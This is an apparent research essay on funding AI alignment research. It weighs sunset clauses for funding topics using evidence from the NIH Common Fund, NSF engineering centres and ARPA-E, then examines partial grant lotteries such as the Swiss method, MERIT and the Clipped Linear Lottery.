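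In the model, the threat of termination also helps by discouraging idleness. Whether it helps on balance depends on whether people would otherwise idle or play safe. In alignment, playing safe seems the greater danger, because many researchers care about the problem for its own sake and a competent team can nearly always produce another benchmark. A funder could therefore guarantee a topic's first term and treat a clear negative result as a success at the first review. It should still tell researchers early if an approach looks weak. Manso finds that timely feedback is essential for exploration, because people need it to know when to change course.

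### Writing the clause

A sunset clause for evaluations might stop new grants and renewals on 31 December 2029, three years after the term begins, or once the funder has committed $60 million, whichever comes first.

The spending limit exists because a budget can grow much faster than the evidence. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. A popular topic could receive several times its planned budget before its end date. But a single grant the size of Resolution's would exceed a $60 million limit on the first day, before there was anything to review, so reaching the limit should only pause further grants until a review can take place.

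The funder should write the review questions at the start of the term, before anyone knows which answers would favour the topic. The *Guide to sunset reviews* from JLARC, Washington State's legislative auditors, covers whether a programme follows lawmakers' intent, runs efficiently, meets its goals and duplicates work done elsewhere. The question about duplication is the most relevant to herding. An alignment funder could ask whether it would open the topic today, given what everyone else now spends on it. It could also ask which results changed what other researchers or AI developers did, and what the funded researchers have ruled out.

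Texas agencies first submit a self-evaluation. Separate staff then check it, interview people and take comments from the public. Those comments stay confidential if they arrive before the staff report. Alignment funders would need that confidentiality even more, because an informed critic of a topic may well depend on the same funder.

Reviewers should be wary of work that appears just before the review. In *Short-term incentives of research evaluations* (2023), Groen-Xu, Bös and colleagues studied about 3.6 million publications by researchers in the UK, where a periodic national assessment influences university funding. Papers published shortly before the deadlines received substantially fewer citations and appeared in journals with lower impact factors. Both trends reversed abruptly afterwards. There may be more than one cause, but Groen-Xu and colleagues conclude that the deadlines probably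 discourage investment in quality and long-term topics.

A topic review would put less pressure on small groups, since one more paper from any of them would hardly affect the result. An organisation that does half the work on a topic has much more reason to time its output for the review. Asking each group for its best work from the whole term would reduce the benefit of rushing out work near the end.

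Choosing reviewers is harder, because the people who understand a topic best usually work on it. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. This is a good argument for letting specialists choose between projects, but a weaker one for letting them decide whether their whole topic should continue, since they all benefit if it does. Specialists could instead present the evidence and answer questions, while people from neighbouring topics make the decision.

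State reviews normally end in renewal, renewal with changes, merger or termination, according to the Mercatus Center. A funder could use the same four outcomes and require a written case and a new end date for any renewal. After a termination, existing grants should run to their agreed dates, perhaps followed by a taper. The funder should also be able to reinstate the topic if there is a new result or circumstances change. Otherwise, reviewers would hesitate to end any topic. They should still expect some of the work to continue under another name, as the functions of more than half of the abolished Texas agencies did.

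### Routine renewals and scarce staff

Sunset reviews seem to become less effective with repetition. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* argues that the first reviews cleared a backlog of low-value agencies, and that the remaining agencies then learned how to survive and review became routine. Several states repealed their laws or replaced them with milder audits. The institute favours sunset laws, and its estimate that they raised income per person by about 27% within ten years is far too large to take at face value. The institute concedes that the effect shrinks considerably when it excludes states without a good match for comparison. Its claim that reviews lost their effect is more believable, partly because it weakens the institute's case.

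Some decline in the number of topics cut is natural, as the example with 20 topics showed. If early reviews have removed most of the poor topics, later reviews ought to renew nearly everything, so a high renewal rate is poor evidence that reviewers are lazy. A funder could learn more by asking an outside panel to review a few topics again without seeing the first verdict.

The Texas process would take far too much staff time for an alignment funder. About 30 staff carry out 11 reviews a year, or nearly three staff-years per review. With 20 topics on three-year terms, a funder would hold about seven reviews a year. At the Texas rate, they would occupy about a quarter of the 70 full-time staff that Manifund has listed for Coefficient's AI work. A lighter review, in which two people spend a month on each topic, would take slightly more than one full-time job, which is still a significant demand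 on a funder so short of grantmakers.

Staff shortages are especially dangerous under a sunset clause, because a topic ends if nobody finds time to review it. Grantees were already waiting for renewal at Coefficient when Muehlhauser wrote *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, and good topics in the same queue could expire by accident. The clause could allow one automatic six-month extension when the funder misses the review, but more than one would turn the clause back into a scheduled review. Archbridge advises against automatic extensions altogether.

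AI could reduce the work these reviews require. *We’re building grantmaking.ai* predicts that AI agents will be able to do substantial work on grant evaluation within a year or two. They could gather a topic's results and trace who used them, which would leave people more time to decide whether the results were worth the money.

Funders can also monitor projects continuously instead of waiting for a fixed date. ARPA-E's managers may end, shrink, extend or expand a project while it is running. *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that the managers often made changes, mostly to timelines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects that they cut short or reduced were less likely to produce early results than other projects that ended up a similar size. This suggests that the managers recognised weak projects, although the cuts may have caused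 some of the disappointing results. Continuous monitoring catches a failing project sooner than a review every three years, but it does not make anyone ask whether the topic as a whole deserves its money. A manager who believes in a topic may replace a failed project with a similar one.

### AI progress and the length of a term

People who expect powerful AI within a few years have good reason to want short funding terms. If only three years of useful work remain, a three-year term leaves no chance to correct a bad choice. With an annual review, funders could move money out of weak topics after the first year and have two years left to use it. Topics can also lose their value quickly, as benchmarks do when models saturate them.

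But a short horizon makes learning less valuable. In the stopping example, the doubtful topic was worth continuing only if a later term was likely. The same reasoning applies to reviews, because they also use resources to gain information. Coefficient Giving points out that organisations need time to hire, expand and make plans. A review after 12 months might therefore judge a new group on five or six months of research, with some of that time spent preparing for the review.

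Annual reviews are much riskier if powerful AI takes longer to arrive. With the strict rule and the 80% pass rate used earlier, a valuable topic has a 64% chance of surviving the two annual reviews in a three-year period. Over 15 years it would face 14 reviews and have about a 4% chance of surviving them all. With three-year terms, it would face four reviews in 15 years and have a 41% chance. Funders who choose short terms are therefore relying on powerful AI arriving soon, and they risk losing valuable topics if it doesn't.

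Coefficient already separates some of its planning by timeline. One team works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across timelines. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking believes that most of the work is worth doing even if AI takes longer. A funder that plans this way could give one-year terms to topics that would be useful only in the near term, and three- or four-year terms to theory. Groen-Xu, Teixeira and colleagues similarly recommend that national assessments use cycles of different lengths in different fields, so that researchers have time for riskier projects.

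If AI takes over much of the research, fixed dates will become a poor guide to when a topic is ready for review. A theory that would have taken five years to produce testable results might take one. The funder could therefore name events that trigger an early review, such as models saturating a topic's main benchmarks or AI companies paying for the work themselves. An early review should consider only whether the event has changed the case for funding the topic. Otherwise, fast progress would expose slow-maturing work to extra full reviews, each of which could end funding for a good topic by mistake.

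## What happened when research programmes had fixed end dates

Public funders have run research programmes with fixed end dates since the 1980s, and their records show what happened to the work afterwards. But none of these funders supported the same topic both with and without an end date, so the records can't show how much difference the dates made.

The NIH's Common Fund and the Engineering Research Centers of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) are two of the best-documented cases. Both are stricter than a sunset clause because they have maximum terms, so even an excellent programme loses its original funding after about ten years.

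### A ten-year limit at the NIH

The NIH consists of 27 institutes and centres, most of which study particular diseases or organs. In 2003 its director, Elias Zerhouni, complained that "twenty-seven fingers without a palm is not a hand," according to NIH's *The Common Fund at 10 Years* (2013). The next year the agency started what is now the Common Fund, a central budget for programmes that no single institute could run alone. Each programme has at most ten years to reach its goals.

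Planning takes about 18 months. The NIH first collects broad ideas from its institutes, outside scientists and sometimes the public. Staff then check what the NIH and others already fund, and turn the chosen ideas into programmes with goals and milestones. Each programme runs for five to ten years. NIH's *A Decade of Discovery* explains that staff consider early on how a programme's work could continue after the funding ends.

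The last stage in NIH's *Common Fund Program Lifecycle* is the transition. An institute or another funder may take over support for the programme, or the programme's results may prompt the institutes to fund other research. A programme can therefore complete its transition without anyone continuing to fund it.

The clearest case of institutes taking over funding involved eight National Centers for Biomedical Computing, which wrote software for analysing genetic and medical data. Their Common Fund support ended in 2013, and in 2014 one or more institutes fully funded each centre. The centres had organised their work around particular medical problems, so the NIH could match each one with institutes interested in the same problems. The NIH published this account around the fund's tenth anniversary, so it shows only that all eight were still funded in the first year afterwards.

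NIH also moved a whole programme on childhood cancer and birth defects, worth $13 million a year, out of the fund in its budget request for 2025. The same request shows how the money ran down in other programmes:

| Programme | 2023 | 2024 (temporary budget) | 2025 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of the research workforce | $36.7 million | $0.1 million | None |
| 4D Nucleome (how DNA folds inside cells) | $27.9 million | $28.4 million | $0.2 million |
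| Illuminating the Druggable Genome | $7.2 million | $0.4 million | None |
| Human BioMolecular Atlas | $44.2 million | $34.6 million | $18.3 million |
| Molecular effects of exercise | $19.0 million | $15.8 million | $8.4 million |

Funding for the last two programmes tapered off, while the first three lost nearly all of theirs within a year. The figures show only when the central funding stopped, and an institute may have funded some of the same researchers through its ordinary grants the following year.

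The limit frees money for new topics. The fund's total stayed at $735 million in 2023 and 2024, yet it could start a $42 million programme on the viruses that live in healthy people, largely because other programmes were ending. But the fund's awards for high-risk research have lasted much longer than ten years. They began in 2004 and were due to receive $193 million in 2025, more than a quarter of the total. These awards go to individual scientists with unusual ideas in many fields, so they aren't tied to a single topic that could expire.

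A handover like that of the computing centres needs somebody to take over the work. The Common Fund can pass work to NIH institutes with their own budgets, but Coefficient Giving has no equivalent, and few other funders could take over a large topic from it. The NIH's model would suit a smaller alignment fund better. Such a fund could open new topics, support each for two or three years, and try to persuade Coefficient or a government to adopt the successful ones. It would have to plan much faster than the NIH does, since alignment budgets can more than double in less than 18 months.

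### Engineering centres after their core grant ended

In 1985, NSF opened the first Engineering Research Centers, where university engineers from several departments work with companies on a large technical system. It originally supported each centre for 11 years, as the White House budget office had asked, and later cut the term to ten. According to the ERC Association's *NSF Program Management*, a centre's annual grant rose from $2.5 million to as much as $4.2 million over eight years and then fell in the last two. A centre could compete for a second term, but only with a substantially new plan.

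*Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers* (Williams and Lewis, 2010) surveyed the directors of the 33 centres that had completed their terms. In January 2010, 27 of the 33 (82%) still existed. The six that did not, one of which had merged into a successor centre at MIT, had all started in the programme's first four years. The oldest centres had had the most time to fail, and many had also spent their last years applying for a second term, which only three centres won.

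The 82% survival rate leaves out centres that never reached the end of their terms. NSF had made 54 awards by then, of which 33 had finished and 15 were still running. The other six had presumably failed a review. If none of those six survived, the rate falls to 27 out of 39, or 69%.

Most of the surviving centres were smaller after NSF funding stopped. NSF had typically supplied a third to a half of a centre's money, and more than 80% of the centres had less funding without it. The median centre had about $2 million a year. One centre's funding had grown tenfold, to $50 million, while another's had fallen by 90%. Sixty-two percent had fewer professors and 57% had fewer graduate students. Two centres had shrunk to one or two professors each.

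The centres also took on shorter and more applied projects as they came to rely more on industry. Companies told the centres that they valued long-term research, but most were unwilling to pay for it. A study in 2000 by the research institute SRI International suggested that strong industrial support could make a centre less likely to survive in its original form, because companies would not fund its basic research or teaching. About two-thirds of the surviving centres told Williams and Lewis that they had changed their field of research or the industry they served.

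So a centre could survive but stop studying its original topic. That might have happened even if NSF had kept funding it, since few research groups study the same thing for 20 years. A fair test would need similar centres whose core grants continued, but there were none because NSF's limit applied to all of them. The answers also came from the centres' directors, who have reason to describe them favourably, so their account of shrinking budgets is more convincing than their view that the centres kept their character.

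The centres that did well usually had a university that valued them, a research area that was still developing, and a plan that professors, companies and administrators had drawn up together. Williams and Lewis warn that these are impressions and that no single factor predicted success. Three-quarters of the directors thought NSF had been too optimistic about centres' ability to support themselves. Yet 60% thought ten years was long enough to establish a centre and change how a university taught and did engineering. They complained most about how suddenly the money stopped, even though NSF reduced it over two years.

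An alignment group would probably find it harder to survive than the engineering centres did. The centres belonged to universities, which kept employing most of the centres' professors, whereas many alignment researchers work at independent nonprofits. AI companies would be the obvious replacement for industrial sponsors, and they might well pay for evaluations or for monitoring tools they can use in their products. They have less reason to pay for theory with no immediate application, or for research that makes their systems look unsafe. An end date would therefore threaten those topics more than the crowded ones, which is another reason to apply sunset clauses to the largest topics first.

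### How seldom reviews end anything

NSF could also end a centre early. It held strict renewal reviews in the third and sixth years. The third-year review was meant to remove centres that were not pursuing their stated goals, and the sixth-year review those without a convincing working system to test their ideas on. Two of the first six centres failed their reviews in 1987, mainly because they were still working like ordinary university departments. NSF reduced their funding gradually, by a third in each of the next two years, to protect their students.

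Later centres did better. By 2014, 8 of 64 centres had failed a renewal review, according to the ERC Association, so the failure rate after the first class was about one in ten. NSF had meanwhile begun using its annual visits to advise centres, which may have helped weak ones improve before their formal reviews. It could also penalise a centre without closing it. When one centre ignored the goals in its proposal, NSF halved its annual funding until it rewrote its research plan.

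The US energy agency ARPA-E reviews its projects much more often. Its managers meet each research team at least once a quarter, and the law requires them to recommend ending projects that fall short. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) uses data that Goldstein and Kearney analysed from the agency's first six years. Managers had ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%. The average project received an extra half-year and $200,000 on top of an average award of $2.3 million.

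Managers rated each project green, yellow or red every quarter. Green meant the project was meeting its milestones, yellow that it had missed some but could recover, and red that it had missed crucial ones and might not recover. Only 7% of the ratings were red. A red project had a 66% chance of being red again the next quarter and a 5% chance of going straight to green. Red was the last rating for 22 of the 25 terminated projects.

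A red rating did not automatically end a project. When a team missed a milestone, the manager tried to find out why, and might then lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. If a team met its milestones too easily, the manager might make later ones harder. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. Some projects recovered after several red quarters, so the National Academies saw a risk in a rule that ended every project after two. The cause might be temporary, such as the lead researcher falling ill.

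This flexibility also lets a manager keep lowering the target for a project that will never succeed. Goldstein and Kearney found that managers reacted more to poor results than to good ones, which is some reassurance. However, nobody knows what the terminated projects would have produced with more time, or how many of the surviving ones should have ended.

These rates are close to the one in Texas, where roughly 8% of sunset reviews led to abolition. The three are not strictly comparable, since an engineering centre faced two major reviews, while an ARPA-E project might face ten small ones. Still, reviewers under all three sets of rules ended little of what they reviewed. At these rates, a funder reviewing 20 topics would close between one and three, whereas the hypothetical reviewers in the earlier example dropped more than half of their 20 topics at the first review.

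Reviews this lenient would seldom close a good topic by mistake, which should ease some fears about sunset clauses, but they would also free little money for neglected topics. A funder that wants a large change in its portfolio would probably need a maximum term or a cap in addition to reviews. It could also decide in advance how many topics each round of reviews must close, though in a strong year reviewers would have to close good topics.

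ARPA-E's records also offer evidence on whether funders should rotate their staff. Managers normally serve three years, so 70% of the projects had at least one change of manager. After allowing for the type of organisation and the size and length of the award, the analysis found no link between a change of manager and early termination or a poor final rating. Projects that changed managers were more likely to file a patent application. These results mildly support fixed terms at an alignment funder, although ARPA-E's written milestones probably make handovers easier than they would be for grants with looser aims.

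It is less clear what happens after a project ends. ARPA-E once ran a programme of 15 projects on capturing carbon from power stations. Another office of the energy department later funded three of them, which may be a respectable result for a programme that deliberately took risks. The National Academies describe cooperation between ARPA-E and the rest of the department as informal and ad hoc, unlike the NIH's matching of centres to institutes.

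Topics can also outlast the programmes that fund them. DARPA, on which Congress modelled ARPA-E, may support work on the same military problem for decades, even as its managers change. When one programme ends, its offices can start another on the next part of the problem. An alignment funder could do the same by accident, closing its benchmarks programme on the promised date and opening one on measuring capabilities a month later. To prevent this, a sunset clause would have to cover the renamed programme too, at least until someone had made a fresh case for it.

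### How alignment topics fade without end dates

Alignment topics have rarely had end dates, so their history shows what happens when funders don't set them. In July 2026 an independent analyst published a dataset of 323 alignment events between 2005 and June 2026, including papers, grants and the founding of organisations. The analyst sorted them into 18 topics and separately counted online papers by keyword. Topics in these records seldom ended, and more often became part of something larger or continued with less attention.

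Reward modelling trains a system to predict what people will approve of. Its last event in the dataset is from 2017, but the work continued as a component of reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way to train chatbots. The analyst counted 25 papers on that method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. By then AI companies were using it in their products, so an alignment funder had little reason to pay for routine improvements. A change like this could trigger an early review under a sunset clause.

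Agent foundations faded instead. The dataset has almost no events on this topic after 2021. The exception is from 2024, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had founded the topic, decided to move from technical research to communications and policy without having solved the problem. Value learning, the study of how a system could infer what people want, also went quiet around 2021. Researchers still publish on both topics.

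These topics may have faded for good reasons, such as the success of large neural networks that the older theory did not describe. But without a scheduled review, nobody had to set out those reasons or ask whether a few specialists were still worth funding.

Some endings were much more abrupt. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligent AI and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power over four years. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders left. The FTX Future Fund gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety in the first eight months of 2022, then collapsed with its parent company that November. Some recipients had to return money. Both cases show that open-ended funding, or a promise of four years, can give researchers less warning than a firm end date, although a sunset clause would not have prevented either event.

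The dataset is a poor guide to how fast topics grew or shrank. The analyst searched recent years in far more detail than early ones, which affects how many events were recorded for each period. A topic without recent events may have had few that were easy to find. The keyword counts can also include irrelevant papers. The analyst had to drop "interpretability" as a keyword on its own because it matched papers from all over machine learning, and most of the 1,777 papers on human feedback may have little to do with safety.

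The funding records are even less complete. The dataset includes about $335 million in individual grants from the start of 2024 to June 2026, while Manifund's tally of funders comes to $566 million for 2025 alone. The two totals cover different kinds of spending, but the gap is too large to treat the dataset as a full account of who paid for what. It cannot reliably show whether a topic lost its funding before or after its researchers left.

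The finding that topics rarely die also depends on a broad definition, because the analyst counts a topic as alive as long as papers on it keep appearing. By that measure, one professor publishing once a year could keep a topic alive after every other group had closed, even though a funder that wanted to revive it would have almost nobody to hire.

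## Lotteries among qualified proposals

Caps, rotating lists and sunset clauses apply to whole topics, whereas a partial lottery chooses among individual proposals that reviewers have already approved. A lottery could therefore reduce crowding only indirectly, by stopping reviewers from favoring the more familiar of two proposals they rate about equally, or by changing what researchers submit.

### The case for drawing lots

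Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed a lottery for the NIH when some of its institutes were funding only about 10% of applications. They argued that reviewers can recognise weak proposals but can't rank the strong ones. They found that scores predicted later productivity barely better than chance among grants that had scored in the top 20%. Other researchers had found a correlation between scores and productivity in the full data set of more than 130,000 applications. Reviewers may therefore be able to tell good proposals from mediocre ones even if they can't rank the good ones.

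In one proposed lottery, reviewers would decide only which applications have merit, and a computer would draw the winners from that pool. If there were money for 10% of applications, the pool might contain the top 20% to 30%. Unsuccessful applicants could enter the next draw four months later without rewriting their applications, but each researcher could enter only one application per draw.

Fang and Casadevall compared their lottery to an index fund, which buys a whole market instead of picking shares, and suggested that random choice can reduce herding and bubbles. The comparison is weak support for this, because an ordinary index fund holds each company in proportion to its market value and therefore holds more of a fashionable industry when investors bid it up. Fang and Casadevall also expected a lottery to help new areas of research, because established fields have more friends on review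 panels. That is more plausible, but it depends on where the favouritism occurs, since a draw removes it from the ranking of good proposals but not from the decision about which proposals are good.

Noisy scores alone do not justify a lottery, because if scores contain any information, a proposal that scores even slightly higher is still the better bet. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, found that among papers rejected by a machine learning conference, those with the best average scores later ranked about 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than a random draw would have. However, that draw covered all rejections, not just a pool of good papers. One researcher spent about 90 hours reviewing studies of random choice and remained unsure whether it would improve grantmaking like Open Philanthropy's. The better arguments for lotteries concern how they change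 the behaviour of applicants and reviewers.

### Less work on proposals

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, treat an application round as a contest. Each researcher has a project of a certain value and decides how much work to put into the proposal. A stronger proposal is more likely to win, but writing it takes time from research. The proposals are useful to the funder only for finding the best projects.

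As awards become scarcer, applicants spend more effort per award to stand out. In the extreme case, with perfect reviewers and one award for a large field, their combined effort is worth as much as the award itself. A lottery reduces this effort because qualifying earns only a chance of an award. If one in three qualified proposals wins, qualifying is worth a third as much, and applicants put in a third of the effort. The effort spent per award therefore depends on the share of proposals that qualify, not the share that win.

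The table applies this to Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative spread of project values, assuming reviewers make no mistakes. The best possible project is worth 1, and effort is measured in the same units.

| How the funder chooses | Average value of a winning project | Effort per award | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 15% win | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| The top 45% qualify and a third of them win a draw | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

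The lottery funds weaker projects but still produces a greater net benefit. Gross and Bergstrom did not fit these values to data, so the size of the gain means little. Real reviewers also make mistakes, which reduces the waste in a competition with few awards, because applicants gain less from polishing a proposal if reviewers can't see the difference.

Two attempts to save applicants' time fit the theory. When Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application in 2014, researchers spent more time on their proposals. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation introduced a short first stage in 2012 but later abandoned it after it failed to reduce the total workload by much. A short form like Coefficient Giving's 300-word expression of interest may therefore save less effort than its length suggests.

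*Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?*, an opinion article, objects that a lottery would lead applicants to develop their ideas less thoroughly. Gross and Bergstrom account for this by assuming that writing a proposal improves the project enough to offset a third of the effort. In their model, raising that fraction would not improve the competition, because researchers would write more until the net effort was the same. But the model assumes that every hour of writing benefits the project equally. If the first week improves the research plan and the third improves only the prose, the harm from a lottery depends largely on which week's work applicants cut.

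The theory fits calls with few awards better than it fits Coefficient, which tries to fund everything above its bar. Applicants face more pressure to over-prepare when a grant brings rewards beyond the research itself, such as promotion. An independent alignment researcher whose whole salary depends on one grant faces similar pressure.

### Avin's simulations

Saving effort does not by itself draw researchers to neglected topics. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin used a simulation to test whether random funding would lead to more exploration. Each square on a map is a possible project, with similar projects close together, and its height represents the importance of what the project would find. When their grants end after two to seven years, researchers try to move to the highest neighbouring square, but they must compete for funding with newcomers who appear at random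 places on the map.

A square's height falls to zero once somebody completes the project, since nobody can discover the same thing twice. In the fuller version, a major discovery also makes similar projects less valuable and creates a new hill elsewhere.

Avin compared several ways of choosing among the candidates:

- Under peer review, the funder picks the highest squares it can see, but it sees only two squares beyond past and present projects.
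- Under the lottery, every candidate has the same chance.
- Under "triage," the funder spends half the money on the best projects it can see and draws lots among those it can't see.
- An imaginary funder with perfect sight picks the highest squares on the whole map.

After 50 simulated years on large maps, the lottery produced much more important research than peer review. In the fuller version of the simulation, the lottery and triage did about as well as perfect sight. Peer review kept money close to earlier projects, where much of the value was already gone. The lottery still did better than peer review when the funder could see three squares, and triage still had an advantage at four or five.

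These results depend heavily on the assumption that newcomers are spread at random across possible research topics, which Avin acknowledges is probably unrealistic. A lottery can fund work on distant topics only if somebody has applied to do it. When a dominant funder marks certain topics as priorities, most newcomers may cluster on the same few topics, and a draw would then pick mostly from those.

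The simulated lottery also differs from a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the proposals they doubt and the draw is among those they approve. The simulated lottery includes every candidate, while triage draws among projects that reviewers can't judge. The simulations are therefore better evidence for reserving some money for a draw among unfamiliar proposals than for the designs funders normally use. *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (Avin, 2018) describes the models behind proposals for random allocation as "fairly abstract."

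Baseline funding also spreads money without ranking projects, by giving every scientist a small, steady sum. Sakamoto's *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding* extends the simulation to this approach, which may suit long-term research better than lotteries do. An alignment funder that tried it would first have to decide who counts as an alignment researcher, and the guaranteed money would give many people a new reason to become one.

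### Choosing who enters the draw

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* distinguishes two-step lotteries from three-step ones. In a two-step lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws among the rest. In the more common three-step lottery, the funder accepts the best proposals outright, rejects the weakest, and draws among those in the middle with equal chances.

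A two-step draw can reject a proposal that every reviewer loved and fund one that barely qualified. Funding the top tier without a draw prevents the worst of these results, but the funder still has to decide where to set the boundaries between tiers.

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a statistical model to set these boundaries. The model estimates each proposal's quality and gives an uncertainty interval for the estimate. If there are k awards, the estimate for the k-th ranked proposal becomes the provisional funding line. The foundation funds proposals whose whole interval lies above the line, rejects those whose whole interval lies below it, and assigns the remaining awards by lottery among the rest.

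Suppose there are two awards for these five proposals:

| Proposal | Estimate | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.4 | 5.0–5.8 | Wins outright |
| B | 4.7 | 4.2–5.2 | One-in-three chance |
| C | 4.5 | 4.1–4.9 | One-in-three chance |
| D | 4.4 | 3.9–4.8 | One-in-three chance |
| E | 3.5 | 3.1–3.8 | Loses outright |

The line is 4.7, B's estimate. B, C and D all have intervals that contain it, so they draw for the second award.

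Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, object that a funder who trusts its statistical model can calculate the expected value of each choice and pick the best, so it never needs a lottery to get the best expected result. In the example, it could fund B. Uncertainty is a reason to randomise only if the funder doesn't trust its probabilities or wants something other than the highest expected value.

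MERIT is designed for a funder that trusts the order of two proposals only when their quality intervals don't overlap, and that wants to protect itself against the worst case. If there is one award and two proposals with overlapping intervals, always picking the first will be wrong if the second is better, while a coin toss has a 50% chance of picking the better one in either case. For any number of proposals, MERIT sets the chances of funding to maximise the expected number of truly top proposals funded under the least favourable order the intervals allow. It never funds a proposal while rejecting one whose interval lies entirely above that proposal's interval. In tests, it roughly matched older methods on expected quality and beat the Swiss method in the worst case, which is what MERIT optimises for.

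Funders can also hold the draw before the review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* describes a German scheme in which the number of winning tickets sets the number of reviews in advance. That would appeal to a funder short of grantmakers, but the draw would discard some excellent proposals unread.

### The Clipped Linear Lottery

Tiers make a proposal's chance of funding jump at their boundaries. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example with eight proposals and two awards. Proposal 8 wins outright, and proposals 6 and 7 each have a 1/2 chance of the other award. If one reviewer gives proposal 5 an extra point, it enters the draw, which raises its chance from 0 to 1/3 and lowers the chances of 6 and 7 to 1/3. Funders adopt lotteries partly to make such small scoring differences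 matter less.

The alternative they proposed in May 2026, the Clipped Linear Lottery, makes the chance of winning rise steadily with the score:

pᵢ = clip(w·uᵢ + b)

Here uᵢ is proposal i's score, usually the average of its reviews on a scale from 0 to 1, and pᵢ is its chance of winning. The funder chooses the slope w, which sets how quickly chances rise with scores, then multiplies every score by w and adds the same number b to each. "Clip" means that results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. The funder chooses b so that the chances add up to the number of awards.

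In the paper's example, four candidates compete for two awards, with w = 2 and b = −0.6. The scores for A and D below are illustrative, since any score of 0.3 or lower for A and 0.8 or higher for D would give the same chances.

| Candidate | Score | 2 × score − 0.6 | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1 |

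The chances add up to 2, as they should. With b = −0.7 they would add up to 1.8, and with b = −0.5 to 2.2.

Drawing separately for each candidate could produce one winner or three. To get exactly two, the funder can lay the chances end to end along a line of length 2. B covers 0 to 0.2, C covers 0.2 to 1, and D covers 1 to 2. The funder picks a random point between 0 and 1 and a second point one unit further along. The first point selects B or C, and the second always selects D.

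If B's score rises from 0.4 to 0.45, b falls to −0.65. B's chance becomes 0.25 and C's becomes 0.75, so each changes by at most 0.05. With five reviews per proposal and this slope, changing one review by one point on a 1-to-10 scale changes that proposal's chance by at most about 0.04.

A slope of 2 provides this stability but lets proposals as much as half the scale apart enter the same draw, and real scores usually bunch much more tightly than that. A steeper slope keeps the draw smaller but gives each review more influence. Goldberg and colleagues prove that their rule is close to the best available compromise. When one in ten proposals wins, reviews are averaged and the slope is in the range a funder would normally use, no rule with the same stability guarantee can reduce the worst-case loss of quality by more than about 10%.

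They tested the older methods on scores from two machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and from the Swiss funder. For each method, they searched for the one-point change in a single review that would most alter proposals' chances of winning. The table shows how much that change shifted one proposal's chance when one in ten proposals won.

| Data | Swiss method | MERIT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
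| NeurIPS 2024 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Swiss National Science Foundation | 0.92 | 0.47 |

A jump of 0.92 is almost as abrupt as an ordinary funding line, where one point can turn certain rejection into certain success. These are the worst cases among thousands of possible changes, though, and most changes would matter far less. The conference tests concerned slots for talks among accepted papers, not grants. The Swiss scores run only from 1 to 6, so one point is a bigger change there than on the conferences' ten-point scales. At the same loss of quality, the Clipped Linear Lottery was much more stable on all three datasets.

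"Quality" here means the reviewers' own scores, which is the more important limitation for crowding. If reviewers overrate a fashionable topic, its proposals get higher scores and therefore better chances, even in a smooth lottery.

### The Alignment Project as an example

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project shows what a three-tier lottery might look like in this field. The institute shortlisted 101 of more than 800 first-round applications and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received funding.

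The institute could instead have funded the best 30 proposals outright, drawn 30 more by lot from the next 50, and rejected the last 21. Each proposal in the draw would have had a 60% chance of being funded. The board could have stopped comparing those 50 once it agreed that all of them deserved funding.

Applicants would have saved little effort, though. About 700 applications would have failed before the draw, and at most 10% would have reached the top two tiers, compared with the roughly 7.5% that actually won. By Gross and Bergstrom's reasoning, saving applicants substantial effort would require a much larger qualified pool. The institute would then have had to help and assess many more applicants, or draw lots based on the short first applications.

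The proposals would also have asked for different amounts of money. A funder with a fixed budget would therefore have to put the 50 in random order and fund them until the money ran out, instead of fixing the number of winners at 30.

### A draw reproduces the mix of topics in its pool

Suppose 35 of the 50 proposals in the draw concern one topic. Each has a 60% chance of an award, so the topic can expect 0.6 × 35 = 21 of the 30 awards. That is 70%, the same as its share of the pool. The actual number would vary only slightly, falling between 18 and 24 in about 97% of draws.

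An ordinary draw therefore does not reduce crowding among applicants, but it can reduce crowding that reviewers cause at the last stage. If the board would have given 26 of the 30 awards to the popular topic out of habit, the draw lowers the expected number to 21. But a board trying to balance the portfolio might have given the topic only 15, and the draw would then make crowding worse.

To change the mix, the funder has to hold separate draws. The table shows the chances if the funder divides the 30 awards between the crowded topic, with 35 proposals, and all other topics, with 15.

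| Awards for the crowded topic | Awards for other topics | Chance on the crowded topic | Chance on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 9 | 60% | 60% |
| 18 | 12 | 51% | 80% |
| 15 | 15 | 43% | 100% |

With an even split, every qualified proposal outside the crowded topic is funded, and only the crowded topic needs a lottery. The funder can't move more funding away from that topic without accepting proposals that reviewers placed in the bottom tier.

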